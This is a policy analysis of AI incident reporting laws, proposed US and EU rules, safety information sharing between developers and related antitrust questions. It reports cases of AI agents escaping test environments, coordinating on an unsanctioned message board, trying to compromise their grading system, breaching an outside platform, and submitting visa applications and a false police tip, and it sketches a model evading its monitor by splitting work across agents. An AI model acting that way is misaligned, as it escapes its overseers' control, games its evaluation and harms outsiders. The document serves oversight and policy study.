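OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. The EU's reporting trigger fits the event much better than California's, because the Code of Practice makes a serious cybersecurity breach reportable whether or not anyone was hurt. If the AI Office treats the breach as a serious incident, it can also expect regular updates and a final analysis of the cause. California had no right to the notification, the updates or the analysis.

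The notice does not prove that EU law required it. The EU duties apply to companies with models on the European market, and this test involved an unreleased model. A signatory may also notify the AI Office out of caution or to preserve a good relationship. OpenAI announced the breach 12 days before the Commission could enforce these duties.

GovAI also criticises the European rules for not requiring an independent investigation. Without one, the AI Office depends on the company's own account of what went wrong unless it uses its powers to ask for more.

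GovAI observes that the public has learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, and takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting regimes. But reports to Cal OES are confidential and its first annual summary is not due until January 2027, so it could have received several reports that the public does not know about. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence of a gap, because officials said the law did not cover it.

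### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote and GovAI published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations to legislators in the American states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
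4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that investigators can tell whose AI agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and make sure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The extension to near misses would have changed the outcome in California, because the injury requirement was the main obstacle. The recommendation about training and internal use would add less than it appears to, because S.B. 53 already covers some internal use. The law leaves two narrower gaps before release. A model still in training may not yet have passed 10^26 operations, and so is arguably not a frontier model, and the deception trigger excludes behaviour that a test was meant to provoke.

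Better attribution and data preservation could help with the problem that the Philadelphia police complained about. A police department that receives a false tip through a web form has no way of knowing that an AI agent wrote it, or which company was running the agent. If agents carried a reliable identifier, the recipient could contact the developer, who would then discover the incident sooner. Preserved logs would help investigators reconstruct what an agent did, which is harder once the company has deleted its records or retrained the model.

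GovAI's recommendations work better together than singly. Adopting only the first, a wider reporting trigger, would bring Cal OES more reports without giving it any new power to act on them, because it cannot order a fix. The other recommendations, independent investigation and compulsory repair plans, deal with what happens after a report arrives.

### Whether wider triggers would discourage voluntary reports

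The Frontier Model Forum's warning that broad mandatory triggers would discourage early sharing depends on a legal duty turning informal messages into evidence. Suppose that a developer's staff notice a model probing the edge of its test environment, and one of them emails a counterpart at another company the same day. No reporting law now makes that email dangerous to the sender. Under a wide trigger with a 72-hour deadline, the email would establish when the company knew. If the event were later judged reportable, the email would prove that the company had missed the deadline. Lawyers would start to review such messages in advance, and staff would send fewer of them. Formal reports carry a similar legal risk, and Hoefer points out that the risk grows as the reports become more useful.

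The events of 2026 give the Forum some support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents without a clear legal duty to do so, and Anthropic disclosed embarrassing episodes. But OpenAI spoke after its victim had gone public, and Anthropic and Meta followed within days, when silence had become riskier and disclosure would attract less attention. The visa applications came to light in October, although the first dated from May. The companies also chose what to describe. Above all, no one can tell from voluntary disclosures how many incidents companies kept to themselves.

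The Forum also worries about the volume of reports, which would depend on which near misses the law covered. A rule that applied to every failed attempt to get past a safeguard could produce tens of thousands of reports. A rule limited to models that leave a test environment and act on somebody else's systems would produce far fewer. Random Lengths News, reporting on an announcement by Governor Newsom in November, described dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, few enough for an agency to read a report on each.

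Wei and Heim treat mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts that one reporting system can combine. A law could require prompt individual reports of escapes that affect outsiders, and leave lesser near misses to a confidential channel that protects the sender. Distinguishing the two kinds of event would be difficult because, as Wei and Heim noted, there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident in July 2025. A developer unsure how to classify an event will probably consult its lawyers before its peers, so part of the chilling effect would remain.

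### Proposed changes to the state laws

On 21 August, OpenAI, which had opposed S.B. 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. The company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines those incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data.

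This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, which had just embarrassed OpenAI, and is closely fitted to it. It requires no injury, and the word "could" appears to bring in some near misses. The visa applications would probably fall outside it, because the model used a public form and the State Department reported no compromise of its systems. The false police tip would probably fall outside it too. The definition would also not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring, since no third party would be harmed, although S.B. 53's existing deception trigger might apply.

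In September Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws, and on 18 November he released recommendations prepared with a group of experts that included Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to Random Lengths News, the recommendations propose that the state expand incident reporting, require outside testing and create a power to order emergency shutdowns. The legislature would have to amend S.B. 53 to change any duty. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign the amendment.

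New York already has a proposed successor to its RAISE Act, called the RAISE Act 2.0, although the original has not taken effect yet. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could use its rule-making power to ask for fuller reports, but it would have much more trouble removing the injury requirement, because the legislature wrote it into the statute.

### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

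The federal government moved quickly in the autumn, without legislation. On 29 September leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Developers were therefore told to report incidents before there was a settled process for doing so.

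Its legal basis is unclear. No federal statute requires frontier developers to report safety incidents. The nearest precedent is President Biden's 2023 executive order on safety test results, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president some powers over industry for national defence. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, though the state laws use the same computing threshold as the order, as Crowell & Moring point out. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI security set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

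A developer that ignored the demand would therefore have a strong defence in court, but it would also have reason to worry about what else the government might do. On 12 June the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described the order as resting on potentially questionable legal authority that was not designed for frontier AI, and as giving the company no due process. A government willing to act in this way can get a good deal of information by asking, but it cannot easily get consistent reports, because each company has to guess what counts as an incident and how soon "immediately" is.

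Federal agencies have begun to define what counts as an incident. The day after the task force's meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. It excludes cases where an attacker directed the agent, for example by planting instructions in material the agent reads. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable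 or imminent risk of one.

These definitions come much closer to the events of 2026 than S.B. 53 does. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident, since the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government process. The practices also call for far more than the four facts on a state form. Under them, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and strengthen their controls before they resume operation. Developers can also share information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. All of this is voluntary, although the government published the guidance within about a week of telling developers that they must report.

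### The reporting provisions before Congress

Congress was already considering incident reports before the summer. In June Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill on reporting alone. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says the bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, and that Moran thought a separate bill would win bipartisan support and pass sooner than a broad package. Unlike a duty to report incidents, this duty would apply as soon as a test showed that a model could do something dangerous. The Hugging Face disclosure then increased the pressure for mandatory reports, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, and representatives introduced two bills on 23 July.

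The more detailed one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Its July text borrows the four state triggers but removes the injury requirement from two of them, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would be reportable. The other two triggers, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, are the same as in the states. The bill does not define loss of control, so a regulation or a court would have to settle whether it covers a model that gets into the wrong website while its operators can still switch it off.

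The bill is also stricter than its June discussion draft, which gave developers 15 days to report, applied only to those with more than $50 million in revenue and, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, had no deception trigger. The July text requires every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, to report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

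Reports would go confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and members of the public could file them too. The developer would have to give the date, information about the incident, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the Under Secretary could require more by regulation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports, so states could keep their access under a federal system. The public would get an annual report with anonymised totals, starting by 1 January 2028.

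Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to submit summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule.

Lieu and Moran introduced the other July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast, however, the bill covers only incidents that occur outside red-teaming or other structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to third parties. Either limit would exclude the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

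The table applies the main definitions to three of the 2026 episodes. Uncertain entries depend on how an agency or court would read terms that the text leaves open.

| Rule or proposal | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not reportable, by California's reading | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| EU Code of Practice | OpenAI notified the EU | Unlikely | Unlikely |
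| OpenAI's proposed amendment | Reportable | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Federal practices (voluntary) | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably reportable | Arguable | Arguable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not reportable | Not reportable | Unlikely |

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have since divided over what should happen to state law. The bill as introduced would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting and other subjects. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect the public more than the bill does and displace weaker ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though he and Trahan are still talking.

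Two newer bills would give the government information before anything goes wrong. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Their earlier outline, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes mandatory incident reporting and lets states exceed the federal rules. Government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them internally or externally, so they might see a breakout during a test without waiting for a report.

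Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. An approval requirement gives a regulator evidence about each model at release, but alone it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not yet tried to release the model. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, has the same limit. MeriTalk reports that it would give the NSA access to models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans.

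Anthropic has written its own draft and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts says the draft would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. Their reports would matter when a developer is slow to recognise an incident or reluctant to admit one. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so states might lose reports they are now entitled to receive.

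The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that Anthropic is offering Congress transparency without much enforcement in exchange for displacing important state laws. Bullock, quoted in the newsletter, gives Anthropic some credit for proposing a reasonable bill but considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways, and says it gives the government almost no power to make rules. With that power, an agency could require better incident reports as it learns which details are useful.

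Bullock argued in July that trading the state laws on reporting, transparency and audits for strong federal equivalents would be a reasonable compromise, because federal agencies have far more capacity to write and administer detailed rules. His reasoning shows why overriding state law is not simply a concession to industry, but it fails if the federal version is no better than what it replaces. Measured against the Hugging Face breach, the FRONTIER Act's definition improves on the states' definitions, but the AI Kill Switch Act's does not.

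None of these bills is close to becoming law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau and colleagues, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The next Congress could reintroduce them, but most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after enactment. If another company's models break into an outsider's systems early in 2027 and injure nobody, the developer will probably not have to report it in California, New York or Illinois.

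## Sharing safety information with rival developers

No AI law in force in December 2026 requires a frontier developer to tell a rival about a danger it has found. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to report to public authorities, as would the main federal bills. Six large companies voluntarily exchange some safety information through their industry association.

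### What the laws and bills require

California's officials may share incident reports with other public bodies, but the provisions that Counsel Stack publishes do not list other developers as recipients. Rivals will have to rely on the anonymised summary that the State of California lists as due each January. If a developer reports a flaw in its monitoring software in mid-January 2027, its rivals may not read about it until January 2028, in a summary that combines it with other incidents. They may have replaced the affected models by then.

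The EU comes a little closer. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a recital (an introductory statement of purpose) in which signatories recognise that cooperation "may involve entering into agreements to share information" about systemic risk. The recital is not binding, and nothing else in the Code requires anyone to send warnings. However, when signatories identify the risks of their models, they must take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel or an initiative that the office endorses. According to the European Commission, signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, which would be a natural place to circulate warnings.

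In Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would likewise send reports to government bodies. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers notify the Defense Department of acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). None of these provisions names another developer as a recipient. A bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Banks would permit competitors to share information but not require it.

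### The Frontier Model Forum exchange

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to share safety information. By May 2026, the forum listed six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or any Chinese developer.

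The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability might be a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards) or a way of corrupting a model through its training data. Threat information covers people who try to steal or tamper with models, and their methods. Capabilities of concern include help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act on its own.

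A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, it may add a rival's jailbreak to its own tests or generate training data that teaches its model to resist the attack. Other members would find a breach hard to detect, since researchers who read that a rival's model can do something learn that it is possible and could use that knowledge in other work. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

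In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements at member companies, but neither the update nor the Forum's May brief gives an example. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

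Members also use the Forum to protect their business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information there about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor extracts a model's outputs on a large scale to train its own. A company loses little by sharing such a warning, because the attacker is an outsider and a successful attack hurts all the members. The same is true of warnings about most jailbreaks. A company has much less reason to describe a failure of its own monitoring. The agreement's categories do not list incidents, although a breakout could count as evidence of a model's autonomy.

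The Forum's public descriptions of the agreement, including the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, mention no deadline for sharing and no consequence for a member that withholds information. The Forum argues that companies share less when they fear legal consequences, and it uses this argument both to oppose broad reporting mandates and to support keeping the exchange voluntary. The argument is plausible for early and uncertain findings, but a voluntary exchange works best for information that companies would want to share anyway.

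### Different detail for different recipients

Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure", in which a developer gives each recipient a different level of detail. Their appendices apply this to cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, only governments would learn which datasets and hardware a developer used, which cloud companies it hired and where it trained the model. Governments, participating developers and independent experts would all receive the results of security tests, full reports of any theft of model weights, and evidence that a model can exploit software flaws or copy itself. In biology, only governments would learn which biological data went into training, while rivals would see how the developer tested for dangerous abilities and what it found. A developer could also send evidence of a dangerous ability to some government agencies and not others.

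Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute information would receive it. This would give companies a reason to join and stop them benefiting from others' reports while hiding their own. However, a company could contribute something trivial and collect everyone else's findings. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that members pay a deposit and recover it in instalments as they take part in good faith, which somebody would have to judge. In a regulated scheme, they would rely on independent auditors and legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

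Reciprocity also has a safety drawback, because a developer that stays out receives no warnings, and that developer may be the least careful. If its model fails in a way that others had already seen, the harm may fall on people who had no say in its decision to stay out. A warning about an urgent danger should therefore go to every developer that might have the same problem, whether or not it has contributed.

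### Direct sharing compared with sharing through a regulator

An unreleased model might escape its test environment by exploiting a flaw in widely used networking software. The developer's monitor might miss the escape because the model spread the work over many short-lived agents.

If developers share directly, the company's engineers could post a technical account to a common channel the same day. Engineers at other companies would ask questions and run the same test on their own models. They could fix the software and adjust their monitors within days. They would also learn which company had the incident, that it has an unreleased model able to find such flaws, and how it monitors its agents.

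Sharing through a regulator would take more steps. The company would file a report by the legal deadline, and the agency would check it, ask for missing details and look for similar cases. Staff would then remove the names of the company and the model, along with dates and other identifying details, and send the lesson to every developer they supervise. Rivals would learn about the flaw, the trick that defeated the monitor, and the existence of a model capable of this, but not which developer has it.

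| What rivals learn | Direct sharing | Through a regulator that removes identities |
|---|---|---|
| Which company had the incident | Yes | Only if they can guess |
| What its unreleased model can do | In technical detail | That some developer's model can do it |
| When it reached that ability | Roughly, from the date of the message | Little, if the agency omits dates |
| How the safeguard failed | A full account, with answers to questions | The general lesson and the remedy |
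| How soon they learn | Hours or days | Weeks or longer |
| Who receives the warning | Members of the exchange | Every developer the agency supervises |

The Hugging Face breach shows how much a full account of an incident can reveal to rivals. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes about 1,200 agents escaping, roughly 95% of them running an internal OpenAI research model and 5% running GPT-5.6 Sol. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Afterwards OpenAI paused some training and its work on the next-generation Astra model. A rival could infer that OpenAI had a capable unreleased model, how heavily it was testing that model, and that its next product might be late. A notice for other developers could leave all of that out, but it would need to warn them that agents can coordinate through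 channels nobody provided, and that they should protect the grading system as well as the boundary of the test environment.

Removing names hides the source of a report better in larger industries. In American aviation, NASA receives confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, removes identifying details and issues safety alerts, while the Federal Aviation Administration handles enforcement. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year, so one crew's mistake is hard to trace. Frontier AI has perhaps a dozen companies, and if only two of them could have trained the model in an incident, the one that didn't will know that the other did. An agency could wait until it has several similar reports and publish them together, but the warning may then come too late to prevent some of the incidents.

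Jailbreaks and software flaws are suited to direct sharing between developers because they need a quick fix and reveal little about a company's plans. Incidents that expose an unreleased model's abilities are better reported through a regulator, as long as it has engineers who can write a useful warning. Neither Cal OES nor the AI Office is currently required to send such warnings to other developers, so GovAI wants laws to ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

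### Two laws that make competitors share safety data

Laws on pesticides and chemicals already require competitors to share safety data, and they pay the company that produced it. In the United States, a company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). Its application needs safety studies that can cost millions of dollars. FIFRA allows later applicants to rely on the first company's studies, in these stages:

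1. For ten years after the EPA registers a new active ingredient, the first company has exclusive use of the studies it submitted for that registration. Nobody else may rely on them without its permission.
2. After that, and until 15 years after the first company submitted a study, a later applicant may rely on it without permission by offering to pay.
3. If the companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days of the offer, either may start binding arbitration. Courts can overturn the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.
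4. Once the 15 years are over, anyone may rely on the study free of charge.

A data owner that refuses to take part in the arbitration loses its right to payment, and an applicant that refuses can lose its registration. FIFRA gives the arbitrators no formula for setting the payment. If a study cost $6 million and there is one later applicant, an equal split would be $3 million. The owner might ask for more, because the applicant also profits from entering the market years earlier than if it had run its own study. The scheme survived a constitutional challenge from Monsanto, which argued that it took the company's property.

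REACH, the EU chemicals regulation adopted in 2006, relies more on sharing costs. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance each year must register it, and those with the same substance normally submit their hazard data together. One purpose is to avoid repeating animal tests. A newcomer that needs results from a vertebrate test must ask the existing registrants for them, and both sides must make every effort to share the costs fairly. If they fail to agree, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer refer to the study once it has paid a share of the cost. The study's owner can claim its share in a national court. If four registrants split the cost of a €400,000 study equally, each pays €100,000. If a fifth joins, the share falls to €80,000 and the first four each get €20,000 back.

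Under REACH, companies share technical data, particularly on the intrinsic properties of a substance, but must not exchange information about production capacity, sales volumes or market shares. A company can submit some data separately if joint submission would disclose commercially sensitive information and cause the company substantial harm.

The limit on market information would also work well for AI. A law could require developers to share how a safeguard failed but forbid them to discuss release dates, customers or computing budgets in the same exchange. Sharing costs would work for expensive safety tests. If one company pays biologists to build a reliable test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, its rivals could use the test and pay part of the cost, and the companies' results would be comparable.

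Payment could also address the basic problem with disclosure, which is that the developer loses while others benefit. In the earlier example, a developer lost 8 units overall by reporting and spared others 50 units of harm. A payment of more than 8 units from the companies that benefited would make reporting worthwhile. Setting the price would be difficult. An arbitrator can examine the invoices for a pesticide study, but an incident report costs little to write, and the developer's real losses are embarrassment and delay. A formula based on the cost of producing the report would therefore pay almost nothing, while one based on the harm avoided would require arbitrators to estimate the damage from accidents that never happened.

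Other parts of these laws fit AI badly. One set of studies can serve two companies that sell the same chemical because the hazards are the same, but each AI developer must test its own model, even if it may share a weakness with another. FIFRA also lets a later applicant rely on a study that the EPA holds without necessarily letting it read the study, whereas an AI developer needs to know what went wrong. Ten years of exclusive use would outlast many generations of models. Most importantly, the EPA can keep an uncooperative company's product off the market. The AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois require no approval before release, so a sharing duty modelled on FIFRA would need some other sanction.

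### When knowing more about rivals raises the risk

Sharing information can also make a race between developers more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

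A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The paper compares teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

The effect is clearest with two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

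- Teams that know nothing choose full safety, so there is no risk of disaster. If one team cut *s* from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 55%, but one win in ten would end in disaster. Its expected payoff would fall slightly.
- Teams that know only their own capability choose *s* = *x*/2. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is about 33%.
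- When both teams know everything, the one that is behind abandons precautions. The leader can then afford a level of safety equal only to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is about 42%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that risk generally rises as teams learn more about capabilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but in a close race, a team that knows a rival is right behind it cuts almost every precaution. They also found that more teams and more enmity between them can raise the risk.

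Sharing safeguards has a different effect. The original model does not include it, but one change adds it. If a shared technique halves the time that precautions take, the team with the highest value of *x* − *s*/2 wins. The leader can then choose a safety level of twice its lead without falling behind, and the risk falls from about 42% to 23%, even though both teams still know everything. A technique that mainly helps the slower team catch up would raise the risk, because it would shrink the lead that allows the leader to be cautious.

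The model simplifies by assuming a single winner, no regulator and no agreements between teams. It also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is. Real developers don't know this, so a report that a rival's model deceived its supervisors might persuade a company that its own models are more dangerous than it thought, and make it slow down. Companies already know a lot about each other's released models from public tests, so safety reports would mainly add knowledge of unreleased ones.

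Which model a finding describes matters most when the finding is about dangerous capabilities. Both the Forum and Kolt and colleagues would share such findings with rivals. Rivals who see that an unreleased model can run a complex cyberattack learn of a danger, but they also learn how far ahead its developer is. It would be safer to give the result to a regulator, and to give rivals only the test and any safeguard that worked. Rivals could then check their own models without learning how another developer's model scored.

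### How US antitrust law treats exchanges between competitors

Even a useful exchange of safety information may create antitrust risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including price-fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it.

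Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even exchanges of price data between competitors are not automatically illegal. Courts consider how concentrated the market is, whether the information is current and specific, and whether it concerns prices or plans. Few companies compete in frontier AI, which makes courts more cautious, but sharing a jailbreak reveals nothing about prices. An exchange can also be evidence of a more serious violation, such as a secret agreement to delay products.

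Lawyers writing on Mondaq compare information about AI threats, model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences to cybersecurity information, which companies can generally share under antitrust law. Discussions of capabilities, release dates or investment in training carry more legal risk because they concern how companies compete. A full account of an incident may contain both kinds of information, as with the Hugging Face breach, so companies have another reason to edit their reports before sharing them.

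Using an intermediary such as the Forum does not remove the antitrust risk. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent federal appeals court decisions on pricing software, both of which depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. Those cases concerned prices, so they offer little guidance on a shared collection of jailbreaks, but they show that courts consider what competitors pool and not only whether they communicate directly. EU authorities can also act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

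The best American precedent for sharing safety information is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in April 2014. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information, such as the signatures that identify an attack and the measures that stop it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this information from information about prices, costs, customers or strategy. In 2015 Congress went further and exempted exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from the antitrust laws.

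The statement would be a good guide for sharing a software flaw that a model exploited. It fits less well when a model deceives its supervisors with no attacker or software flaw involved. Its protection is limited because it only describes how two agencies intend to use their discretion. A court may find it persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts must judge covered ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance are generally liable only for actual damages, instead of the triple damages normally available in antitrust cases. A joint project to build safety tests could qualify. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that the Act only partly protects agreements to slow development.

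### Whether a legal duty would remove the antitrust risk

A federal duty to share would remove most of the antitrust risk for the information it covers. A company that sends a report because a statute requires it has not agreed with its rivals to do so, and courts can set antitrust law aside where it clearly conflicts with a later federal scheme. Congress could remove any doubt by stating in the statute that compliance does not violate the antitrust laws.

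The statute would protect only the sharing it requires. If engineers at six companies received a compulsory report and then discussed postponing their next models, the statute would not cover that conversation. REACH similarly requires companies to exchange hazard data but forbids them to exchange information about their market behaviour.

A state duty to share safety information is less secure than a federal one because federal antitrust law overrides state law. Private conduct under a state law is immune from antitrust liability only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises the conduct. If California required developers to send incident reports straight to each other, and no official reviewed them, a court might decide that the state was not actively supervising the exchange.

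Sharing through a regulator largely avoids this problem because each developer communicates only with the agency. Officials remove the commercial details and decide which lessons to circulate.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent other paying subscribers across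 the country.

The complaint concerns the pace of development, and the plaintiffs do not object to companies exchanging safety information. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They also cite a July statement in which senior staff from several companies acknowledged the pressure not to slow down unilaterally and asked the government to support a global effort.

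The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement. Public statements of support made on the same day are weaker evidence than a contract or a private promise, and parallel behaviour alone does not prove a conspiracy. The statements could still matter if the companies then acted together.

If the suit goes forward, whatever its merits, the plaintiffs could ask for messages between the companies' safety staff to look for signs of a deal. Companies that expect this will have their lawyers review what engineers send to rivals. Companies can reduce the risk by defining each exchange narrowly, leaving out release plans and making their own decisions afterwards, as the lawyers on Mondaq advise. These precautions also slow the exchange.

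### The debate over an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between companies or to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The argument for a waiver is that companies face large damages if they misjudge the law, and official reassurance cannot stop a private lawsuit. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

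Congress was already considering the idea. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed similar language in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Schiff and Banks introduced their bill on 23 July, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) lists a House bill on the same subject dated the same day.

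The Schiff-Banks bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information in good faith about listed risks, which include weapons development, disruption of critical infrastructure and models evading human control. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's development or release if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. Latta's version would also require notice to the FTC.

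Under both versions, a company that receives information must use it only for security purposes and have internal controls that limit other uses. Neither version's provisions on information exchange protect price-fixing or the sharing of price and cost data. Under the Senate bill, the Attorney General could seek an injunction against an agreement likely to increase the overall risk, for instance by holding back safety research along with other work.

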